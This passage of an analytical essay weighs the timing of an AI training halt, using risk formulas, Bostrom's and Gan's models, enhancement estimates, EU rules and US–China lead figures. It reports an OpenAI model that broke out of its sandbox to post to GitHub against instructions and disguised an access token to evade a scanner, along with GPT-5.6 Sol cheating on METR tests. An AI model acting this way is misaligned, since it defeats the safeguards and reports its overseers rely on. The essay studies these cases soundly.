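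But a halt today would leave researchers with a general model, A, whereas in 2019 they had none. The two methods are also evidence for the other side, since researchers developed both on models weaker than GPT-4. If lessons from those models carried over to stronger ones, some of what researchers learn from A should help with B.

Existing models also have more left to fix than they seemed to in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks without anyone tricking it into doing so. Belrose did not count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, as failures of alignment, because people can manipulate even a well-meaning assistant, but that reasoning does not apply to Sol's cheating. Researchers with nothing newer than Sol could spend a long time finding out why it cheats and how to stop it.

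Some of Belrose's other points could even support a halt. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number in them, which nobody can do with a brain. If this access is valuable, researchers should be able to learn a good deal from A. She also expects that if progress is gradual, developers can use a well-tested model to help align the next one. Somebody would then have to test A thoroughly before the company uses it to help align B.

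Her objection is much more serious for a long halt. Researchers are unlikely to run out of things to learn from A in three months, but they might after five years, and their theories about stronger models would still be untested. Krueger and PauseAI set no end date, so they have more reason to worry about this objection than a company that wants to finish one assessment.

### Faults that appear only in use

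A weak model may not be capable enough to show a fault that matters in a stronger one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case in an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods.

The company had assigned the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest rules asked for them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

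In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It said openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and more thorough testing of older models probably would not have either, because they were less persistent. This supports Belrose, but how OpenAI fixed the problem supports the other side. OpenAI suspended internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, because a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something nobody would have approved.

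Engineers then replayed a few of the earlier situations. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was low-severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. But the company was judging its own work and gives no figures for the improvement.

OpenAI needed the new model to find these faults, but it did not need that model's successor to repair them. If A has such faults, the company can look for them during a halt, because staff and customers will still be using A. To repair them, it would only need permission to retrain A. Faults that A is too weak to show cannot be found until B exists.

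### Using the next model to do the research

B might also do some of the safety research. It could search A's training data for tasks that reward cheating, invent attacks on the monitoring software, or run experiments on A's internals. A can do some of this too, so waiting loses only the research B could do beyond what A can. People would have to check B's work, especially if the company used B to judge whether B was safe.

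Suppose the company can stop only once, for three months, either before it trains B or just after. With A's help, safety researchers remove 23 percent of the later danger in that time, the pace in Gan's scenario. With B's help, they work twice as fast and remove 41 percent. The other numbers are the invented ones used before. A carries 0.2 points of risk a month, the step to B carries 1.0 point, and B carries 0.4 points a month. Let $L$ be the total danger still ahead once B is in use, if the company makes no stop.

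| | Danger removed | Danger added by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before training B | 0.23 × (1.0 + *L*) | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Stop after training B | 0.41 × *L* | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

Stopping after B is better if

$$0.41L - 1.2 > 0.23(1.0 + L) - 0.6$$

which simplifies to $L > 4.6$ points, roughly. If $L$ is 10, the later stop reduces the danger by 2.9 points and the earlier one by about 1.9. If $L$ is 3, the earlier stop saves about 0.3 points and the later one almost nothing. The later stop can't reduce the 1.0 point from the step to B, because the company has already taken that risk. It is worth choosing only if models after B are much more dangerous and B is a much better research assistant than A.

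### Waiting once the dangerous system exists

Bostrom turns his comparison with surgery into a formula for how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Let $p_0$ be the chance that it would kill everyone if developers launched it today, and suppose safety work removes a share $g$ of that risk each year. He sets the yearly death rate at $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one, because superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

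$$t^* = \frac{1}{q}\,\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+q)}{m_0-m_1}, \qquad q = -\ln(1-g)$$

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the formula gives these waits:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 19 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.2 years | 10 percent |
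| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1 percent |

The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

Someone who also cared about future generations would usually wait longer, because the loss from extinction would be far greater than the lives of people now alive. In the online version of the paper, Bostrom says he set that analysis aside and that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, interprets the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

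The formula assumes that research removes the same share of risk every year. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, so he turns to a model in which progress depends on which systems researchers can study. Before the dangerous system exists, they can work only on its weaker predecessors and don't know which design will matter, so progress is moderate. Once developers have built the system but not yet released it widely, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, he expects the easy problems to run out and progress to slow to roughly its earlier pace for several years, then become very slow.

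In this model, whose results Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the best delay after the system exists is often between a few months and a few years. If developers can also choose how quickly to build the system, going faster is often better because the productive period starts sooner.

This is close to Belrose's view that researchers learn most from the newest system, but Bostrom wants to use that system for research before releasing it. The company would train B on Monday and keep it isolated for the extra months of study, which would delay B's release but not its training.

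The plan assumes that most of the danger comes from the launch. In Bostrom's model, nothing developers do with AI before launch can cause the catastrophe, although he mentions that weaker systems might make the world more dangerous. If B could escape or do serious harm during training, the company would have run that risk before the productive research began. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make that possibility hard to dismiss.

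Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know the true risk and tests the system repeatedly. Each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. If the risk stayed at 95 percent, the system would pass three tests only about once in 8,000 attempts ($0.05^3$). It would pass all three about half the time if the risk stayed at 20 percent, and about 73 percent of the time at 10 percent. Such tests can reveal a very high risk but barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

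A developer with tests does best to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than set a launch date in advance. According to Gan, a related result from Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) shows that an adaptive speed limit, which changes with the evidence, gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how people will learn about a technology's dangers. Because a fixed six-month halt doesn't change with the evidence, it could end while tests were still failing or continue long after researchers had the answers they needed.

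### What a year is worth in Gan's scenario

Gan uses his equation for state and step hazard to compare halts at different dates. His scenario covers his whole capability scale. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. METR found that AI at Anthropic was still mostly assisting human researchers in October 2026, so the scenario probably had not begun, and even a halt at its start would come later than one that begins on Monday.

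The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. To work out how productive safety research would have to be, Gan assumes the second case is equivalent to a 12-month halt at the start, with computing power frozen.

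A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the productivity Gan chose, a year of research cuts this to 35.6 percent of its size, while waiting adds 0.018:

$$0.356 \times 1.386 + 0.018 \approx 0.511, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.511} \approx 40\%$$

Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model match the 40 percent estimate, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

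Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates do not cover the same period or exactly the same event, but they suggest that few people should treat 75 percent as an established starting point.

### Learning first, then following the old schedule

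Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months. The delay limit stands in for foreign rivals, because the AI Futures Project thinks the closest one would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The model does not include the rivals themselves, so it cannot show what would happen if a halt made them speed up.

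The ceiling for all companies together is 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times as much. The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, therefore has to reach at least $\ln 57$, or about 4.05. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, $S$ grows by 0.236 a month at the productivity that fits the 40 percent estimate. The minimum time is then

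$$\frac{4.05}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the permitted delay. If research is less productive, the 17.2 months grows in proportion. Below 0.57 of the fitted productivity it exceeds 30, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because this calculation sets aside no computing power for building the final model.

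Gan's proposed solution is "learn-then-replay". The company halts capability research for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original 18-month schedule, a year late. The plan relies on his assumption that computing power doubles every six months, even during the halt. At full speed, capability research took half of the company's computing power. A year later the company has four times as much, so the same research takes only one eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety.

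Resuming development brings back the step hazard, which is as large as the state hazard in this scenario. The company must therefore learn enough to halve the danger once more, which requires a total $S$ of 4.74. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, it learns 1.96 during the first year and 2.78 during the other 18 months, which is just enough. This makes 0.69 the plan's productivity bound, the lowest productivity at which the company keeps both promises. Another plan might work between 0.57 and 0.69, but Gan has not found one.

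At that bound, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the fitted productivity, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Both results also depend on the company spending far more on safety after the halt than it would have otherwise. Stopping for a year and then returning to normal would achieve much less.

The plan also imposes a large loss on customers, who get no service for 30 months. Gan puts this loss at 13 percent of the value of five years' service, but 100 percent of the value of the first two years. If a regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would then get 39 percent of the computing power, the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, and the risk would be 8 percent.

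Less productive safety research would make the halt harder to end. Gan also simulates a rule that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling and moves the freed computing power to safety research. If that research is half as productive as his fitted estimate, the rule delays development by 25 to 33 months, depending on how he sets the hazards, instead of 12. A company that promised to wait until its models were safe enough would face the same problem and would not know beforehand how long the wait would be.

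This assumes that early safety knowledge keeps its full value. If half of it is lost, learn-then-replay needs productivity of about 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. So Belrose's objection could defeat the plan in this scenario even if research on weaker models were still quite useful.

### Early and late halts

Safety research might also become more productive as models improve. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month halt that moves research computing power to safety. After the halt, the company follows the old schedule with its usual spending on safety.

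| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the halt starts in month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

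Delaying the halt helps noticeably only if better models make research more productive and early findings also go out of date. Even then, halting at the best date reduces the risk by only about three points more than halting immediately. Whether the findings last makes a much larger difference, about 15 points.

A late halt can protect only against danger that is still ahead. In Gan's scenario, a quarter of the total hazard comes before month 15.1, which gives a probability of

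$$1 - e^{-0.25 \times 1.386} \approx 29\%$$

If a halt began then, the overall risk would still be at least 29 percent, even if researchers learned enough to remove all later danger. That is about twice the risk that remains after a halt at the start. The later halt would also leave people exposed to a much more dangerous model during the research. After month 16.7, a further month of waiting adds more danger than the research removes, even with the freed computing power.

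A ceiling on the monthly hazard can rule out early halts as well as late ones. For the last row of the table, only halts that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet a ceiling of 0.15 a month, about three times the original ceiling. Researchers learn too little about the final models during earlier halts, and later halts begin after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, although starting at month 9.2 would give a lower total risk.

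The timing of a halt would matter even if safety research produced nothing. In that case, a 12-month halt at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power grows during the halt and the company later spends less time at each dangerous level. A halt that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk. The calculation excludes any extra danger from developers rushing to catch up.

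Gan and Bostrom differ mainly because they disagree about when the danger arises. If nearly all of it comes at launch, developers lose little by building the system quickly and studying it before release. If danger accumulates during development, people will already have faced some of it before the best research can begin. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when a pause would do more good. Gan's model does not include that possibility.

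Companies could better estimate the right date by testing models they already have. They could apply a safeguard developed on A's predecessor to A, without changes, and measure how much of its effect remains. They could also give two research teams the same safety problem, with one team using A and the other using its predecessor. If the safeguard still works and A helps only a little more than its predecessor, there is less reason to train B before doing the research.

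## What stays dangerous while training is halted

People will keep finding new uses for A even if the company doesn't train B. Premise 4, that a halt would not make the existing models much more dangerous, can still be true if these uses add some danger. It is false if A becomes far more dangerous during the halt, either because outsiders find better ways to use it or because the company moves B's engineers to work on A.

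### How A improves without a new model

A post-training enhancement is a gain in what an existing model can do, from better tools, better prompting or cheap further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made what seems to be the first systematic estimate of how large these gains are. They asked how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power $C$ and then enhanced does as well as a plain model trained with $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is

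$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing power to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. On those tests, the tools improved the smaller model more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

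| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1 percent | Unchanged |
| Answering questions with a web browser | Over 13 | 0.01 percent | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Writing 100 solutions and picking the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05 percent | 200 times higher |
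| Training a small model on a larger one's answers | About 10 | 2.5 percent | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. But they ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Researchers may have picked tests on which their methods did especially well. A gain of 5 on one test is also less useful than five times the training, because more training usually helps with everything, while an enhancement often helps with only one kind of task.

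Newer evidence is mostly about the harness (or scaffold), the program around a model that calls it repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-4, without retraining, solved 2.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing software bugs, with an early harness and 28.3 percent with a better one. Someone who assessed GPT-4 with only the first harness would have missed nine tenths of the problems it could solve with the second.

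Building a good harness used to take skilled engineers, but a model can now do it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 49 percent on four tests without one. With the best of these harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4, which had no harness, on all four tests. The company's customers could therefore use A to improve weaker models during a halt.

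Stronger models seem to gain less from a better harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a coding test ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the harness. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 percent. This is probably partly because a model that already solves three quarters of a test has less room to improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that a specialised harness also has little left to add because developers now train their models so heavily on coding.

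If that is right, the gains could still be large on tasks that developers don't train for. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that harnesses raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the model unchanged. The higher-scoring runs also used more computing power, which may explain part of the improvement. Developers presumably avoid training their models to make weapons, so testers shouldn't assume that A's score in that area is close to the best it could do.

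It isn't clear how much of this would happen in three months. In the invented example, A carried a constant 0.2 points of risk a month. Suppose instead that the company moves B's engineers to A, and A's risk rises to 0.3 points in the second month and 0.4 in the third. The wait now adds 0.9 points instead of 0.6. Counting until testers have assessed B, halting first is better only if assessing A removes more than

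$$\frac{0.9}{2.2} \approx 41\%$$

of B's risk, up from 27 percent. In the six-month count, with B's risk at 0.2 points a month after assessment, the threshold rises from zero to about 14 percent. This assumes that the new tools don't make B more dangerous as well. They probably would, and a company that started B at once would also spend the following months enhancing it. So improvements that people would make to any model are a weak argument against waiting. Improvements that happen only because B's engineers have nothing else to do are a stronger one, and the company can prevent those by giving the engineers safety work.

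### More users and more copies

A also becomes more dangerous as people give it more to do. One team at OpenAI used an agent to build a product of about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools it needed. Many companies are at that early stage with A, and a halt would not stop them from connecting it to their code, customer records and payments. Each connection lets a mistake by A do more damage, even if A makes no more mistakes than before. Davidson and colleagues mention a model that researchers connected to robotic equipment for making chemicals.

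The chips that would have trained B might speed this up. In one comparison, a model working alone took 20 minutes and \$9 to produce a computer game that didn't work. The same model in a fuller harness with several agents took six hours and \$200 and produced a working one. If the company uses B's chips to sell A more cheaply, more people can afford to run it in the fuller harness.

The company can at least switch A off. If A is open-weight, anyone with a copy can enhance it cheaply. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about \$50 million. An enhancement that takes 1 percent of that costs \$500,000, and one that takes 0.01 percent costs \$5,000. Only a handful of companies could pay for the original training, but a great many people, including criminals, could pay for the \$5,000 enhancement.

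A halt on frontier training would not stop weaker open-weight models from catching up with A either. Researchers trained Orca, the 13-billion-parameter model in the last row of the table, on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks. This method can't raise the frontier, because it needs a better model as the teacher. But as long as A is on sale, people can collect its answers and train other models on them. After a long halt, the best model might be no better than before, but many more people might have a model close to it that nobody could withdraw.

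### Telling a repair from an improvement

Because retraining A is training, a halt needs an exemption for repairs and a rule for deciding which runs count as repairs. The rule could be based on how much computing power a run uses, what the run is for, or what it does to the model.

Computing power is the easiest of these to check. EU guidelines use it for a related purpose, to decide when an outside company has changed a model enough to be responsible for it as a new model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators generally presume that it does if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

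A threshold of one third is far too high for a halt. For models with systemic risk, the class with the strictest duties, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. That is more than three times the largest new training run that the draft international agreement would allow. The enhancement that used the most compute in the 2023 survey took about 10 percent of the original training compute, so a one-third threshold would allow every enhancement surveyed. A 1 percent limit would block a few, but it would still allow the web browser enhancement, which took 0.01 percent. It would also miss every improvement that comes from prompting or a new harness, since those need no training.

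A rule based on purpose would ask the company to explain what each run is for. But one run often makes a model both safer and more capable, so an honest company and an honest inspector could disagree about how to classify it. OpenAI trained its long-horizon model to remember its instructions for safety reasons, but a better memory also helps with long projects, including both honest work and cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of making models behave as people want, was also one of the largest enhancements in the survey. OpenAI used it, along with examples of good answers, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, at about 0.3 percent of the original training cost. The improvement in following instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the computing power, though Davidson and colleagues think this figure overstates the gain because the training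 aimed at exactly what the test measured. On many other language tests, there was no gain.

The third possibility is to test A before and after, and to allow the new version only if it is no better at dangerous tasks. This is closest to what people actually want to know. But the result depends on the harness, so testers have to use the best one they can find both times. A model that has learned to refuse may also score badly on a task it can still do, which would make an improvement look like a repair. Small gains add up too. If the rule lets each repair raise A's abilities by 2 percent, twenty repairs could raise them by

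$$1.02^{20} - 1 \approx 49\%$$

unless testers compare every version with the original A instead of the one before.

The best rule would probably combine a low limit on computing power with tests that compare the new version with the original A, and require the company to return to the earlier version if the new one fails. The few available testers would still have to check every repair. The company also can't know whether a run is allowed until the run has finished, so it would have to keep the new version isolated until then.

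### When the older model is the worse one

Even with a good exemption for repairs, a halt treats new systems more strictly than existing ones. Huber (1983) argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that American safety law had this bias throughout. An agency had to show that an old source of risk, such as coal power, was dangerous before it could set a standard, while a company had to show that a new product, such as nuclear power or a new pesticide, was safe before it could sell it. An agency could therefore keep a new product off the market simply because it did not know enough about the product's safety.

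Huber thought politicians preferred this because banning a new product seems to do little harm. People complain when they lose something they already use, but they don't know what they have missed if a better product never reaches them. But most new products replace old ones, so banning one may reduce or increase the total risk, depending on what people use instead. The United States had banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada had done the opposite, so one of them had presumably banned the safer product. When a third sweetener, aspartame, came along, the US regulator could not approve it just because it was safer than saccharin. Huber wanted regulators to compare each new product with whatever it would replace.

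For A and B, the comparison has two parts. Let $p$ be how often a model misbehaves in a given number of tasks, and $h$ the average harm when it does. Replacing A with B reduces the danger for the same amount of use if

$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} \times \frac{h_B}{h_A} < 1$$

If a new model misbehaves 40 percent less often than the old one but does twice as much harm each time, it is 20 percent more dangerous overall (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). A company that reports only how often the model misbehaves can make it look safer than it is.

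Huber also believed that new technologies are almost always safer than the ones they replace. Findings on AI models from 2025 and 2026 give this only limited support. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only a small improvement on GPT-5, so $h$ had probably not risen much. If so, even a modest fall in misbehaviour would have made the new model safer than GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more in METR's tests than earlier public models did. This may be partly because Sol is better at finding ways to cheat, which would still be a reason for concern.

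OpenAI's long-horizon model, which broke out of a sandbox where earlier models had given up, was probably worse on both counts. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by comparing the model with and without them, so it did not show that the model with safeguards was safer than its predecessor.

Better behaviour also doesn't always require a new model. On a test of truthfulness, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT did better than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The improvement came from training done after pre-training, and a company could give A that kind of training without building B. Huber's argument is therefore strongest when only B's pre-training could fix a fault, or when a badly written halt forbids the company to retrain A. If engineers can repair A, a halt doesn't have to leave customers with the worse model for long.

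### Europe's longer deadline for older models

EU law has a mild form of the division that Huber described. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, developers who put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations, while developers of later models must meet them from the start. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The rules include extra duties for the most advanced models, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Until August 2027, the office can therefore act against a new model for a fault that developers of older models still have time to correct.

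The deadline also covers some modified models. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that if both the original and the modified version were on the market before August 2025, both get the extra two years, and if both came later, neither does. A developer could also make its own model from early 2025 considerably more capable and keep the later deadline, because the guidelines treat everything it does after pre-training begins as part of the same model. This may not matter much in practice, since models that old are now well behind the frontier and the advantage ends in 2027.

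The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, have a more lasting effect. A system already in use when those rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The amending regulation published by the Council of the EU (2026) in July moved this cut-off from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the deadline for general-purpose models. Companies now have 16 to 24 more months to put a high-risk system into use and keep the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

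The EU had a practical reason for giving developers time to comply with its AI rules, because they had built their systems before they knew the rules. But a company with an exempt system has a reason not to redesign it, even if the new design would be safer. A training halt could create the same incentive if it counted every significant change to an existing system as a new model.

### Withdrawing A as well

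People who want to halt first can reply that A need not stay in use during the halt. PauseAI wants to require approval for releases as well as training, and would allow only models without dangerous capabilities. If the company withdrew A for the three months, the wait would no longer add 0.6 points of risk. Halting first would then be better as long as assessing A reduced B's risk at all.

Withdrawing a model is a good answer to premise 4 if the model runs only on the company's own computers, but it makes the halt much more disruptive. Customers would lose a service that some depend on, and many would switch to something else. If the substitute carries 0.3 points of risk a month, withdrawing A adds 0.3 points of risk over the three months. Huber's question about what people will use instead applies to A as much as to B. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would be a particularly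 bad substitute.

Restricting A might be better than withdrawing it. The company could limit A's tools, check who its customers are, and cap the computing power that an unknown customer can use on one task. A cap would make it harder to generate hundreds of solutions and pick the best, but it would barely limit an enhancement that needs little computing power, such as a web browser. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying protections before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous. Suppose that level is a score of 50 on some test, and testers think better tools could add 20 points. The company would restrict A once it scored 30. Choosing the 20 is difficult because nobody knows how much several enhancements can achieve together.

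None of this works on copies of A that are already on other people's computers. PauseAI points out that new ways of running existing models could drastically change what they can do, and suggests limiting publication of these methods. That might slow criminals down, although they could still develop the methods themselves. It would also slow outside testers, who need the best methods available to find out how dangerous A has become.

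## What a halt achieves when other developers keep training

Premise 5 of the argument for halting first is that the developers who halt do enough of the world's frontier training that their halt reduces the danger. This is more likely if the halt is short, because a developer that stops for less time than its lead is still ahead when it resumes.

### How far apart the developers are

Most estimates of these leads rely on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings on models that anyone can download. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* and Mathur report the figures Amodei gave when he announced Anthropic's delay.

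| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, in The Business Times |
| Between US and Chinese models | Generally 6 to 12 months | Amodei, in Mathur |
| Between US and Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Between the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months in April 2026 | CAISI |
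| Between closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| The same, in cyber abilities only | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The true gaps may be larger. Epoch dates models by their public release, and US companies often hold back their best models for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the US lead over China. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests, compared with private ones, underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

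The estimates also look backwards. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. The second matters more for a halt, but it is a forecast. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi was at least five months behind in the first sense. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that pace, Kimi's developer would need

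$$\frac{159.4 - 151.6}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.7 \text{ months}$$

to draw level if US companies stopped. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

### When one company stops

Suppose a company is $G$ months ahead of its nearest rival and halts for $D$ months. If the rival carries on at its usual pace, the halt delays the world's most advanced model by

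$$\min(D, G) \text{ months}$$

A company with a two-month lead can delay the frontier by six weeks if it stops for six weeks, but a three-month halt delays it by only two months. A halt by a company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay it at all.

The halt still prevents accidents in the company's own training and the theft of B. But if a rival offers an equally dangerous model, C, customers can use that instead. In the invented example, the company avoids the 1.0 point from the step to B while it waits, but customers' use of C adds much of the 0.4 points a month that B's use would have added. The step to C is dangerous whether or not the company halts. Engineers may also leave for the rival, and if the company rented its chips, the rival may be able to rent them instead.

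Accidents could also still happen at other developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at Google and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Meta's Muse hacked into another company during a test.

Companies stopped separately in autumn 2026, and their rivals kept working. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September and, according to KTVU, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Anthropic continued at the faster pace that METR measured in October. A list of public launches would not include its three unreleased models.

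Companies have good reason not to promise to stop alone. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, it loosened the promise in 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. When Anthropic later chose to delay its next model anyway, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

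### When one country stops

Together, the US companies have much more control over how quickly the most advanced models improve. If they all stopped training for three months, the most advanced model at the end would probably be no more capable than the one at the start. Their lead over China would shrink from about seven months to four. Even if their lead started at four months, the smallest Epoch has recorded, they would still be slightly ahead.

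The effect of a longer halt depends on how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. One form is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Followers can also copy published methods, or buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did.

ChinaTalk builds its estimate of this benefit on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth slightly more, so China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

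ChinaTalk applies these figures to milder slowdowns, but they also give a rough forecast for a halt. Chinese developers could match the halted US models in about seven months by learning from them. To go further, they would need their own computing power and methods, and would take 13 or 14 months to reach the same level that way. They might therefore stay near the US level for about half a year before passing it. A 12-month halt, the longest delay that Gan's regulator would allow, would eliminate the US lead but end shortly before China moved ahead.

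I would not put much weight on the exact months.

The institute had little evidence on distillation, and other estimates vary a good deal. The 16-fold advantage would also shrink if US companies stopped installing chips during the halt while Chinese companies continued.

If A stays on sale, Chinese developers can keep learning from it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in September that a campaign by Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding the model's reasoning and flagging suspicious requests have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around these measures. The measures work less well for coding, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses.

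A halt in US training would deprive developers elsewhere of new US models to distill (use to train their own). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each new generation of US models they distill. CNAS uses this to argue for faster action against distillation, but it also means that stopping US training would slow some Chinese training.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that better estimates would settle the matter. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If politicians always want a larger lead, the US may never begin a halt, even when its lead is large enough to allow one.

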